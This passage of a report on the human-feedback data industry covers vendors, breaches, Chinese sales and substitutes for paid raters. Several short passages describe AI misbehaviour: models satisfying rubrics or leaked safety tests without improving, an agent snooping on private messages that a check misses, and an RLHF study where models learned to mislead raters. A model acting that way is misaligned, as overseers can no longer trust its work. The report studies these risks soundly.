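The closure also affected customers who reached Mechanical Turk's workers through other Amazon services. Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) explains that SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI can no longer send jobs to those workers. Companies used these services to label training data and to have people review a model's output. Pawloski said that some insurance and travel companies still relied on the platform and were scrambling for alternatives.

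A client can move its tasks to Prolific in a few days, but it will get different people. Unless it kept some old items for comparison, it can't tell whether the new raters apply the same standard as the old ones. Workers can't take an approval rating earned over many years to another platform. Much of the best research on pay, including the typo experiments by Ho and colleagues, used Mechanical Turk, so nobody can repeat it with the same pool of workers.

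Amazon could presumably have afforded to keep Mechanical Turk open. Independent vendors are threatened by thin margins and demanding clients, while a small service inside a huge company can close because managers would rather spend their time on something else. Amazon also trains its own AI models, so Mechanical Turk was never an independent seller in the sense used here.

### Appen's lost half

Appen is the seller with the best financial record to study, because it is listed on the Australian stock exchange and has to publish accounts. Founded in 1996, it sells work done by what it describes as a crowd of more than a million contractors who speak over 500 languages. According to Stock Analysis' *Appen Revenue* (2026), its revenue in US dollars was:

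| Year | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $447 million |
| 2022 | $388 million |
| 2023 | $274 million |
| 2024 | $235 million |
| 2025 | $233 million |

Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, but most of Appen's decline came earlier. By 2023 revenue had already fallen by $173 million, four-fifths of the whole drop. The decline outside China also continued after the contract ended. Appen's *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026) excludes the Google contract from its comparison and still shows a 21% fall in 2025 revenue for the division that covers everywhere except China, Japan and Korea.

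The gap between Appen's China division and its business elsewhere widened in the first half of 2026. Appen (2026) reported that revenue from the China division, which includes Japan and Korea, rose 80% to $76.2 million, while revenue from everywhere else fell 27% to $43.7 million. The division brought in 64% of operating revenue, up from 41% a year earlier. Before depreciation and similar charges, it made $12.1 million, while operations elsewhere lost $4.5 million. Appen attributes the division's growth to generative AI projects, some for Chinese technology companies expanding abroad.

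Appen's accounts also show how unevenly orders arrive, which outsiders can rarely see. The table excludes Appen's China division. The two figures for late 2025 are calculated from the profit and profit margin that Appen reported for the last quarter.

| Period | Average revenue per quarter |
|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $29.9 million |
| July–September 2025 | $26.6 million |
| October–December 2025 | $41.5 million |
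| January–June 2026 | $21.9 million |

Revenue jumped by more than half from one quarter to the next, then fell to about half that level. Appen attributes the jump mainly to new projects, including one, expected to be worth a little over $10 million, that grew faster than planned. It attributes the fall to lower volumes on some existing projects. Excluding the largest client, revenue in this division grew 65% between the first and second quarters of 2026, so that client may account for much of the fall. A company that had hired enough recruiters and reviewers for December would have had about twice as many as it needed by spring.

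Five clients provided 68% of Appen's revenue in the first half of 2026, a slightly smaller share than a year earlier. The company's loss shrank from $19.3 million to $4.5 million, but half of the improvement came from lower depreciation and amortisation, which are accounting charges for past spending. To reach $270 million, the bottom of its forecast range for 2026, Appen would need 25% more revenue in the second half than in the first. This is plausible, because its revenue was 26% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the first.

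Even Appen, which advertises a million contractors, is relying less on its crowd. Employees assigned to projects accounted for 29% of its spending on project labour in the first half of 2026, up from 20% a year earlier. Spending on these employees rose 66%, while spending on crowd workers rose 6%. Much of this shift may reflect how the China division staffs its work.

Appen lists data quality first among its priorities in its report to shareholders, but the report contains no measure of it, such as agreement rates, error rates or results from clients' tests, so shareholders can't tell from it how good the company's raters are.

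### Scale AI and the price of a shareholder

Scale AI was founded in 2016 and won Google, OpenAI and Meta as clients by supplying large numbers of contractors through its platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. One of its programmes for Google, Bulba Experts, was supposed to use people with authority in the relevant fields. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, published on the technology site Futurism, summarises internal documents about the programme that *Inc.* magazine obtained in 2025. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents called spam, including gibberish, wrong information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

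Former workers described how this happened. One who reviewed contributors' work said clients asked for people with particular degrees, but nobody verified the degrees, and that managers once assigned 800 spammers to the team. Many spammers still got paid, and some who were caught came back by disguising their location.

Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company removed spam before delivering anything to customers. Both accounts could be largely true. Suppose 30 of every 100 submissions were spam. If Scale caught 90% of them, 3 of the 73 items it delivered would be spam, or about 4%. If it caught half, the share would be about 18%. *Inc.*'s documents show that cheats got in, but nobody has published how much of their work reached Google.

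Google was still a Scale customer more than a year later, whatever it had received. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because labs that compete with Meta worried that Meta could learn about their plans.

The structure of the deal did little to reassure them. According to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes. But Wang is still Scale's chairman and is also Meta's chief AI officer, so a rival lab that orders data from Scale is buying from a company whose chairman runs Meta's AI work.

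OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence that the deal drove clients away. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) attributes it to a conflict of interest. However, in Metz's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI was already winding down the work because it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could offer. *Forbes* had also reported that the wind-down had been going on for months. But OpenAI's finance chief had said just after the deal that the company intended to keep working with Scale. The deal may have hastened a decision that OpenAI had mostly made.

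Later that month Business Insider reported that Scale had kept confidential information about projects for Meta, xAI and other clients in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. This gave clients worried about secrecy a reason to leave that was unrelated to Meta.

Scale cut about 14% of its workforce a month after the deal. Since then it has put more effort into AI systems for companies and government agencies, with clients such as the Mayo Clinic, EY and the US Department of Defense. Dina (2026) reports in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that this applications business is on course to overtake the data business within 18 months. DeSouza, who took over in August 2026, made his career running companies and selling to large businesses.

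In early December 2026 Scale laid off dozens of people from its frontier data team, which works with the big labs. A spokesperson said the company was still investing in that business and was restructuring the team to suit clients' changing needs. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) lists OpenAI and Google among the team's clients, which seems to conflict with the reports that both had left. The two labs may have kept or resumed some work with Scale, or the list may be out of date.

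Scale could still do well. It had about 1,300 full-time staff in mid-2026 and was aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue, compared with a reported $870 million in 2024. But if its applications business overtakes its data business, Scale could prosper while supplying the labs with less human feedback than it used to.

### Surge AI's premium

Surge AI sold a similar service at a much higher price. Edwin Chen founded it in 2020 after working at Twitter, Google and Facebook, where he had struggled to get well-labelled data. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* reports that he started it with a couple of million dollars of his own savings. He dismissed other vendors as "body shops" that threw people at the problem, according to *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature. Surge recruited workers through a platform called Data Annotation Tech. It was more selective than Scale and paid around $30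 an hour.

By 2024 Surge had passed Scale, with more than $1 billion in revenue and no outside investors. Z Finance cites a *Forbes* figure of about $1.2 billion. Not counting raters, Surge had about 110 employees, compared with more than a thousand at Scale. TBPN Digest reports that Surge charged two to five times Scale's rates.

That premium is the best evidence for Surge's quality, because labs can test data by training on it and have little reason to keep paying extra for data that doesn't help. But the evidence is indirect, since a lab might also pay extra for speed, secrecy or fewer bad batches to reject. Some buyers may also assume that a high price means high quality when they can't judge the quality themselves.

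Most of the direct evidence about Surge is the company's own description of itself. Fortson (2025), in *The army of fact-checkers marking AI's homework*, relays its claim to have recruited a million of "the smartest people in the world". That description can't be true of a million people, and a buyer can learn little from the number who registered about who will do the work. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, notes that there is less first-hand public evidence about Surge than about some of its competitors.

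The one favourable outside judgment comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to EconoTimes, the firm believes Surge sold reinforcement-learning environments to two Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these did a lot to improve the labs' models. These environments are simulated workplaces that give a model tasks and score its performance. If SemiAnalysis is right, Surge is good at building exercises that make models more capable, but there is almost no public information about whether its raters make careful judgments about harm.

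### The break-in at Mercor

Mercor's clearest failure so far was in security. In March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that programs use to connect to AI models. Mercor was one of the companies affected and, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), the first to admit it publicly.

The gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* puts the claim at hundreds of gigabytes. The gang had good reason to exaggerate because it had data to sell, and Mercor confirmed the breach but not what the gang had taken. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the stolen data allegedly included personal information and video interviews with experts, but that it was unclear how much of the labs'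 training data was in it.

The reported asking price for non-exclusive use of a substantial part of Mercor's finished work was $1 million. Mercor was then paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day.

Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, a spokesman confirmed in a report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced in *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its datasets, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also investigated.

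Raters had more to lose from the breach than the labs in one respect, because they can't change their faces or employment histories the way a company can rewrite its instructions. A class action over the breach covers more than 40,000 people. Another complaint alleges that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the data with clients, and used recorded interviews to train AI models. Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits' claims. Even if it wins, a doctor considering signing up now has a reason to hesitate before handing over identity documents and a video interview.

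If a vendor's leaked files contain the prompts and rubrics that a lab uses to check for dangerous behaviour, anyone who obtains them can also learn what the test looks for. Another developer could then train a model to pass the test without making the model safer. There is no public evidence that this happened with Mercor's files, but labs run this risk as long as they send their rubrics to outside companies.

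Commercially, Mercor recovered within months. Most of its other clients evidently decided that they needed the experts more than they feared another leak.

### Handshake, micro1, Prolific and Snorkel

Handshake is growing very fast and, according to Z Finance, employs about 800 experts full time. A vendor has to pay employees even when orders stop, so if a large one can employ raters profitably, that would weaken the argument that only labs can afford a stable group of them.

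The companies also compete for the small permanent staffs that run them. In February 2026 Mercor tried to hire employees away from micro1 with signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million, according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026). A $1 million bonus would pay for 20,000 hours of rating at $50 an hour. Vendors seem to think that people who know how to design and run a project are scarcer than raters.

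Prolific started by serving academic researchers and has since moved into AI training. It stands to gain from the end of Mechanical Turk, whose workers were already moving to competing platforms. Snorkel AI began as a Stanford project that let people write programs to label data instead of labeling it by hand, and it now also sells data made by experts. Its growth is harder to document than Handshake's, but its move into expert data suggests how strong the demand for experts became.

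China has a similar boom. Huxiu reports that UniPat, a data company less than a year old, was in talks in September to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Z Finance estimates that Chinese developers' combined budget for advanced data is at most about 2 billion yuan a year. At around seven yuan to the dollar, UniPat's valuation is nearly nine times that. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is rumoured to be leading the investment, with Tencent also taking part. If so, other Chinese labs may have the same worry about UniPat that Google had about Scale.

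### Selling to both sides

American vendors' sales to Chinese labs could soon lead to new rules, but the evidence for the size of this trade is weak. The *Forbes* figure of $500 million a year for the six largest labs came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

The reported total is also hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement that Chinese clients bring in less than 1% of its revenue. At $2 billion in annual revenue, that is less than $20 million, or under 4% of the reported total. Either other vendors make nearly all of these sales or one of the figures is wrong. In November 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine American companies to Chinese clients, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Invisible, though the kind of work and the strength of the evidence varied.

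ChinaTalk said it had seen data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Mercor's own guide from September describes how its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, but doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba. After training, the model solved 27% of a separate set of 480 tasks on the first attempt, up from 16%. This is one of the few public figures on how a vendor's data affects a model. However, it comes from the seller, and it measures the model's skill at tasks, not how well Mercor's raters judge tact or danger.

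Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that the US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China but ignores sales of training data, which it could stop under existing law. In November two committees of the House of Representatives recommended that Congress examine the trade. Scale has tried to use the issue to its advantage. Fenkell (2026), in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, writes on Scale's behalf that the company has a long-standing policy against selling to Chinese labs, has never done so, and has lost revenue as a result. The policy may be sincere, but it also suits Scale, which has lost AI labs as clients and is seeking business from the Pentagon.

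Chinese demand has helped Appen, which isn't American, to survive. The company once relied on Google and now depends on a single division centred on China for nearly two-thirds of its revenue.

### Quality, neutrality or timing?

The table separates gross revenue from what is left after paying raters and other direct costs. Reports on Scale and Surge don't make clear which of the two they give, so their figures may not be comparable with the others.

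| Seller and model | Highest reported revenue | Left after raters and direct costs | Main client risk | Evidence on quality | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, open crowd platform | Unknown | Unknown | Clients depended on one owner's interest | Studies found heavy chatbot use | Closed |
| Appen, managed crowd | $447 million gross (2021) | 40% in 2025, or $93 million | Five clients bring in 68% of revenue | No figures in its accounts | Half its former size, growing in China |
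| Scale AI, managed crowd and experts | About $870 million (2024), basis unclear | Unknown | Meta's rivals distrust it | Leaked documents describe spam, and Scale says it removed it | Moving into applications |
| Surge AI, selective vendor | $1–1.2 billion (2024), basis unclear | Unknown | A few large labs | High prices and its own claims | Privately held, sells to several labs |
| Mercor, expert network | $2 billion gross (annual rate, June 2026) | 33%, or $660 million | Model companies bring in 91% of revenue | Its own benchmarks and training results | Growing, valued at $20 billion |
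| Handshake, graduate network | Nearly $1 billion gross (annual rate) | Unknown | A few large labs | Little public evidence | Growing |

Every seller with published or leaked accounts depends on a handful of clients, and those clients change their minds quickly. Palazzolo writes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that data companies have been important to AI but not absolutely crucial, and that their customers have occasionally cut spending. In most of these cases, the change came from a client's new training method, a shareholder, or a flaw in someone else's software, rather than from the seller's ordinary work.

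Data quality explains less about which companies succeeded than one might expect. Google stayed with Scale for more than a year after the period of heavy spam and reportedly decided to leave only when Meta bought a stake in the company. Perhaps Scale's filters worked, or Google found the rest of the data good enough. But if Google had been quick to punish bad work, it would probably have left sooner. The strongest evidence that quality does matter is Surge, which grew larger than Scale while charging far more. Chinese buyers also blacklist vendors whose data fails their tests, so quality probably matters most for programming and other work where a lab can measure the results.

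Neutrality clearly mattered to Scale's clients, but it can't explain who won their business. No AI developer owned Appen either, yet its revenue outside China fell in the year that Scale's clients were looking for new suppliers. Labs would consider an independent vendor, but it still needed the people they wanted. Mercor's experience suggests that clients are also more forgiving of a leak than of a rival owning shares in their vendor, perhaps because they expect a company to fix a leak.

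Timing is the explanation that best fits the cases. When labs moved from simple labelling to expert work, Mercor already had a system for recruiting and interviewing professionals, and Handshake had a decade's worth of graduates on file. OpenAI was shifting towards newcomers such as Mercor even before the Meta deal, according to a person who spoke to Metz. The deal then led more clients to look for a supplier. SiliconANGLE's *Investors offered to fund AI data startup Mercor at $10B valuation* (2025) reports that Mercor's annualised gross revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September. Appen's workforce did not suit American demand at the time, but the company was well placed in China, where Huxiu estimates that the boom in data companies arrived six months to a year later.

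The role of timing is easy to overstate, because timing always looks good in hindsight and the table omits start-ups that moved at the same time and failed. Timing is also hard to separate from quality. If a lab wants legal rubrics, a vendor with lawyers sells better work than one without, even if both are equally careful.

Labs that run ablations on vendors' data have evidence that could settle the matter, but none has published a comparison that names the vendors. A lab that finds an unusually good supplier has a strong incentive to keep quiet, because telling its rivals would drive up the price.

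## Can AI labs replace bought human feedback?

Labs can already replace many of the judgments they used to buy. A model can compare two chatbot answers for a fraction of a cent, and a computer can test a program without human feedback. But people still have to decide what counts as a good answer and check that the automated judgments follow that decision.

| Substitute | What it replaces | What people still supply |
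|---|---|---|
| AI feedback guided by written principles | Routine comparisons | The principles, and tests of the finished model |
| Model judges with rubrics | Grading of long answers | The criteria |
| Automatic checks | Opinions on whether code works or a proof holds | The tests, and the statement to prove |
| Simulated work environments | Ratings of an agent's work | Realistic tasks, records and pass conditions |
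| A lab's own staff | The vendor | All of the judgments |

### Judging by written principles

Anthropic published the best-known form of AI feedback, *Constitutional AI*, in December 2022. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. After training on the rewrites, the model produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. The reward model learns about harm from these choices. People wrote the principles and still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

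In 2023 Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and AI feedback in *RLAIF*, using summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from the same model before that training 71% of the time, and the figure was 73% for a model trained on human feedback. When people chose between the two trained models' summaries, they preferred each about half the time. The researchers estimated that a judgment cost about $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. AI feedback replaced human raters only in training, and people still judged the resulting summaries.

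That comparison used an easy task and models far weaker than today's, so AI feedback has probably improved since. Its dependence on earlier human judgments is harder to remove. The instruction "Choose the less harmful answer" doesn't specify whether a frank reply about drug doses protects or endangers the person asking. The judging model's choice depends on its training, which usually included human feedback that some lab paid for. A lab that stops buying such feedback still relies on the old judgments, including any that people would no longer make.

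### Model judges and rubrics

Yunzhong He of Scale AI compared rubrics to exam marking when he spoke to Silicon Valley 101. If a professor writes the marking scheme, a teaching assistant who knows much less can grade the papers. Similarly, a weaker model can grade a stronger one if an expert has written down what to look for.

The savings can be large. Suppose a lawyer earning $100 an hour spends three hours on a rubric, and the vendor's markup brings the bill to $450. If a model then uses the rubric to grade 5,000 practice answers, the rubric adds 9 cents to the cost of grading each one. With the same markup, having the lawyer spend ten minutes grading each answer would cost $25 per answer, or $125,000 in all.

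But a chatbot trained on those grades can learn to satisfy the criteria without doing the job well. If the rubric gives points for mentioning three statutes, a memo can earn those points without applying any of the statutes correctly. Someone competent still has to read a sample of the answers, and that person is often another expert from the same vendor.

He said that labs had quickly collected the rubrics that were easy to get, and that demand for rubrics on text answers was somewhat lower in 2026, though still large. Yiyou Sun, a Berkeley researcher on the same programme, thought that work on experts' subjective judgments had hardly gone far enough. They largely agreed once He explained that he meant a trend in what labs buy. Models haven't mastered these fields, but labs' interest has shifted from models' written answers to the actions they take.

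### Automatic checks and simulated workplaces

A computer can check some answers without a judge by running a program against tests, comparing a final number with the right one, or verifying each step of a formal proof. Fatigue and bribery don't affect these checks. In programming and mathematics, they have probably replaced more of raters' work than AI feedback has.

Automatic checks only cover what somebody specified. A program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, and a valid proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* points out that simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences, which is why its developers still built reward models.

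Simulated environments extend automatic checking to office work. According to He, an environment contains a task, the tools to do it, an isolated computer system to do it in, and a way to verify the result. A check might confirm that an agent wrote the right record to a database. If the agent produces a report with charts, the check may need a rubric, and some environments also collect people's preferences between results. Labs disagree on the right mix of these methods. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, uses only checks that a program can run.

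Environments take a lot of human work to build before a model can use them. Sun's project, Agents' Last Exam, involved more than 300 professionals and covers 55 occupations. Its experts submit projects they have done, and the team adds the environment and the checks. Vendors that sell ratings also sell environments, so a lab that stops buying ratings may spend the same money at the same company.

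The risk for alignment is that the designer of a check forgets to cover some bad behavior. An agent might issue a customer's refund correctly but also read private messages it had no reason to open. If the check covers only the refund, training still rewards the agent. Somebody has to notice the snooping, decide that it matters and add a check for it.

### What one judgment costs

The table compares prices for people and models. The figures for paid raters include the markup of a vendor that pays raters two-thirds of its revenue. The small model is Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic launched in October 2025 at $1 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $5 per million written. It judges each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and uses as many tokens as Lee and colleagues' judge did.

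| Who judges | Assumptions | Cost of one judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Two short readings of a pair | About $0.002 |
| Larger model at five times the price | 3,000 tokens read and 1,000 written | $0.04 |
| Human rater, as reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* | One comparison | $0.10–0.70 |
| US data worker on $15 an hour | One minute | $0.38 |
| Physicist on $170 an hour | Ten minutes | $42.50 |
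| Attorney on $400 an hour | Ten minutes | $100 |

A person's comparison therefore costs roughly 40 to 300 times as much as the small model's. Crowd workers can't close that gap by accepting less pay, so to keep the work they have to supply something the model doesn't.

### Sending only some items to people

A lab can have models label the easy items and pay people to label the rest. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides items by how uncertain a model is about them. A fast model labels the least uncertain items, a slower reasoning model the middle group, and people the most uncertain. To set the boundaries between groups, the developer has people label a random sample, then picks the cheapest boundaries that keep a cautious estimate of the error rate under a chosen limit.

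To promise an error rate below 5%, the developer needs a large enough sample. If 100 random checks turn up three errors, the observed rate is 3%, but a 95% upper limit is about 5.8%, which is too high. If 500 checks turn up 15 errors, the observed rate is still 3%, but the upper limit falls to about 4.3%, which is below 5%.

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the method cut costs by 78.51% compared with using only human experts and kept errors below 5%. Zeng and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, which is reasonable for mathematics problems with known answers. Their guarantee covers only the average error rate. If 4% of a project's items are jokes in one dialect and the model misjudges all of them, the overall error rate can still be below 5%.

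*Skywork-Reward-V2* applied the idea to preferences on a much larger scale. Its developers had people check a small set of pairs, trained a reward model on AI labels, and looked for checked pairs that the model got wrong. For each mistake, they found up to eight similar pairs and had several language models label them, using human-checked examples as guides. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs, and models selected the rest of the 26 million in the final training set without people. People had fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, or under 2%. At $0.10–0.70 each, those checks would cost at most $350,000, while checking all 26 million would cost between $2.6 million and $18.2 million.

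One of the larger Skywork models scored 70.6 on a benchmark of real human preferences and 75.1 on a companion benchmark of correct answers, compared with 64.2 and 64.4 for the best earlier open reward model in the comparison. The gain was larger on questions with a right answer, as one might expect when models do most of the labeling. When the developers left out parts of the process, they found that the human labels and the strict instructions for producing them both mattered. The raters could use search engines and chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves.

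Other researchers have tried to find where human effort is most useful. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed budget between correct labels and people's preferences among AI outputs, and prove that their method approaches the best possible precision as the data grow. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes an earlier method, HyPER, which predicts how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels. HyPER's experiments tested only reward models and choosing the best of several answers, so they don't show whether a chatbot trained on the mixture would behave better.

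*Who Should We Listen to More?* divides the budget for human feedback among groups with different preferences and leaves the remaining comparisons to AI. This can catch errors that routing by uncertainty alone would miss, because a model can be confident and wrong about a group it knows little about. But the lab must first know which groups exist and have some human answers from each.

A seemingly simpler compromise, showing everyone the model's answer and asking them to correct it, may not save any money. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, people labeling quotes from New York community meetings took an average of 54 seconds per quote without help and 66 to 91 seconds with AI suggestions. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the extra time. The suggestions also changed people's labels, so a lab could pay as much as before for less independent judgments.

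### Can a model pass for a human rater?

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* makes the best case for replacing people on classification tasks. The study had 13 language models label 100 texts from each of 14 political science papers. Its three authors, all PhD students, labeled the same texts from the same written instructions, without discussing them.

| Tasks | Students' agreement with each other (alpha) | Models' agreement with students, excluding the oldest model |
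|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Seven with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

The models did much worse on texts the students disagreed about. On the seven clearer tasks, the models matched one student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed with each other, but only 66% of the time when those two disagreed. Rewriting the instructions for one task raised the students' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64 and improved the results of most of the recent models, although two small models did worse. For some projects, spending money on clearer instructions may therefore help more than paying for more raters.

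The 165 crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did on the same texts. But each worker labeled only 20 texts, and half of those texts were chosen because the models disagreed most on them. The students weren't trained coders or specialists in all 14 subjects. As a check, five specialists labeled texts from two of the papers, and the students didn't disagree with the specialists noticeably more than with each other.

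These results don't show that a model can replace people on questions of value. In a classification task, people judge whether a text fits a definition, and whoever wrote the definition can settle a dispute. In a preference comparison, people say what they want, so their answers are what the lab is trying to measure. The study's closest task to a matter of taste was about emotive rhetoric. Pairs of students agreed on it only 53% of the time, no better than chance, and matching a standard that people don't share wouldn't show that a model can replace them.

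A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still miss what a large minority prefers. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. Two people picked at random agree 52% of the time. A model that always chooses A agrees with a random person 60% of the time, but its choices never reflect the 40% who prefer B. A lab can use this model to find the most popular answer, but not to learn how opinion is divided.

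*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaces one human rater at a time with a model and tests whether the group's overall agreement stays within a set margin. The model passed on film ratings, though it hadn't seen the films, but failed on political fact-checks. Failing doesn't prove that it was a bad fact-checker, because the test may have had too little data to show equivalence. Passing is also weak evidence when people disagree a lot, because even random ratings will hardly change a group's agreement if it is already near chance.

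### When people can no longer judge the answers

Better models reduce the need for ordinary raters because they can do the rating themselves and because they give answers that ordinary raters can't assess. Although anyone can tell whether a joke is funny, few people can find the flaw in a long argument about condensed matter physics.

A lab can't easily solve this problem with a bigger crowd. Suppose it wants a verdict that is right 85% of the time. If each crowd worker is right 55% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority vote needs about 107 workers. At $0.38 each, that costs roughly $40, about the same as ten minutes of a physicist's time. If the workers are right only 52% of the time, the vote needs about 670 of them and costs about $250. The physicist is then much cheaper, even at $170 an hour. But crowd workers who don't understand physics will often fall for the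 same confident error, so no number of them may be enough.

Some evidence suggests that training can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. Ordinary RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. The models and time limits differ from those on today's expert projects, but the cause is general. When raters can't check whether an answer is correct, they can only reward it for looking right, so training makes answers more convincing whether or not they are correct.

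Hiring experts delays the problem but doesn't remove it. A lawyer can check a familiar type of contract, but a model may produce an argument that draws on six areas of law, or more code in an hour than an engineer can read in a month. AI assistants can help. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) found that a model caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. People working with the model caught about as many as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs.

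A lab that relies on this help is no longer buying a fully human judgment. An expert who reads only the passages that a critic model flags will miss whatever the critic misses. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends sending people the texts on which models disagree. This saves effort but has the same weakness, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Labs can limit the damage by also having experts judge a random sample without hints, but this will be expensive, and a lab learns little from it once experts can't judge the answers unaided.

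However good models get, people keep an advantage in judging what they themselves value. A patient who can't assess a treatment plan can still say whether a longer life is worth more pain. As models improve, labs may need less human feedback on whether an answer is correct and relatively more on what people would choose once they understand the options.

### Using the lab's own staff

A lab can also avoid vendors by having its employees do the work. Meta tried this in 2026 with its Applied AI unit of about 6,500 engineers and product managers, many of whom it had reassigned by email. 凤凰网's *强制抽调员工组建AI团队，Meta内部怨声载道* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on WIRED and Business Insider, describes them writing test questions and coding exercises for AI models. Meta explained in an internal notice that its models were still worse than people at technical work and needed real examples of how people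 use computers.

Meta formed the unit at about the time it paused its work with Mercor, but Mark Zuckerberg gave a different reason for forming it. He said in a leaked recording that ordinary Meta employees were, on average, much more capable than outside contractors. That may well be true for programming, but it is no reason to think that employees know better what the public wants from a chatbot.

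The arrangement isn't obviously more expensive than hiring through a vendor. Assuming each employee costs Meta $300,000 a year, or $150 an hour, the unit costs nearly $2 billion a year, about as much as all of Mercor's clients together were paying. A lab that hires software engineers through a vendor at the top advertised rate of $120 an hour pays about $180 with the markup. Meta probably loses more by giving up the software these people would otherwise have built.

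The staff assigned to Meta's Applied AI unit hated it. They had to join or leave the company, and some called the unit "the gulag", according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026). Stan reports that Meta's chief technology officer also called the reorganisation "atrocious". Zuckerberg conceded in a memo that the company had made mistakes, and *“公司把我们当狗用！”Meta上下都在质疑扎男的AI冒进* (李, 2026) reports that he planned to shrink the unit. Salaried staff don't need to rush to earn a living, but those who see the work as punishment have little reason to do it carefully.

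Employing raters doesn't remove the security risk either. In April, Meta began tracking employees' activity on their work laptops to gather training data. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against recording their clicks and keystrokes. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that a security failure then exposed private conversations and performance data inside the company.

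Meta's draft is an extreme case, and a lab that hires willing raters should do better. In-house teams suit confidential safety tests and long projects, because the lab can explain exactly what it wants and have the same people judge old items again. They are poorly suited to work that needs 50 nurses for two weeks or opinions from 40 countries. Employees also know what their managers hope to hear, so a lab that relies only on its own staff to judge a model's safety loses an outside check.

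### Less demand, or fewer and dearer hours?

One forecast is that demand for human feedback will shrink as models learn to judge outputs themselves. Another is that labs will buy fewer hours but pay more per hour. The table compares both forecasts with what had happened by late 2026.

| | If demand shrinks | If labs buy fewer, dearer hours | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple crowd work | Falls | Falls | Mechanical Turk closed, and Appen shrank outside China |
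| Total spending on people | Falls | Can rise | Rose quickly at Mercor and Handshake |
| Pay per person | Flat or lower | Rises | Up from about $50 to $133 a day at Mercor |
| Hours of work | Fall | Fall | Unclear |

Demand for much of the simple work has shrunk, as forecast, but so far demand has not shrunk overall. Mercor's payments to contractors rose from more than $1.5 million a day around March to more than $4 million a day in August, while the company put its workforce at about 30,000 both before and after the increase. Investors expect more growth. According to Silicon Valley 101, the valuation of AfterQuery, which sells training data, reportedly rose from $300 million in April to $3.2 billion in September.

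The other forecast, that labs will use fewer but more expensive people, fits better, though the evidence for "more expensive" is stronger than the evidence for "fewer". The rise in daily pay at Mercor could come from higher rates, longer hours or both. Some of the new work, such as tagging Instagram videos for Meta, isn't expert work. Meta also drafted 6,500 employees, which suggests that labs still want large numbers of people, although now more to write problems than to pick the better of two answers.

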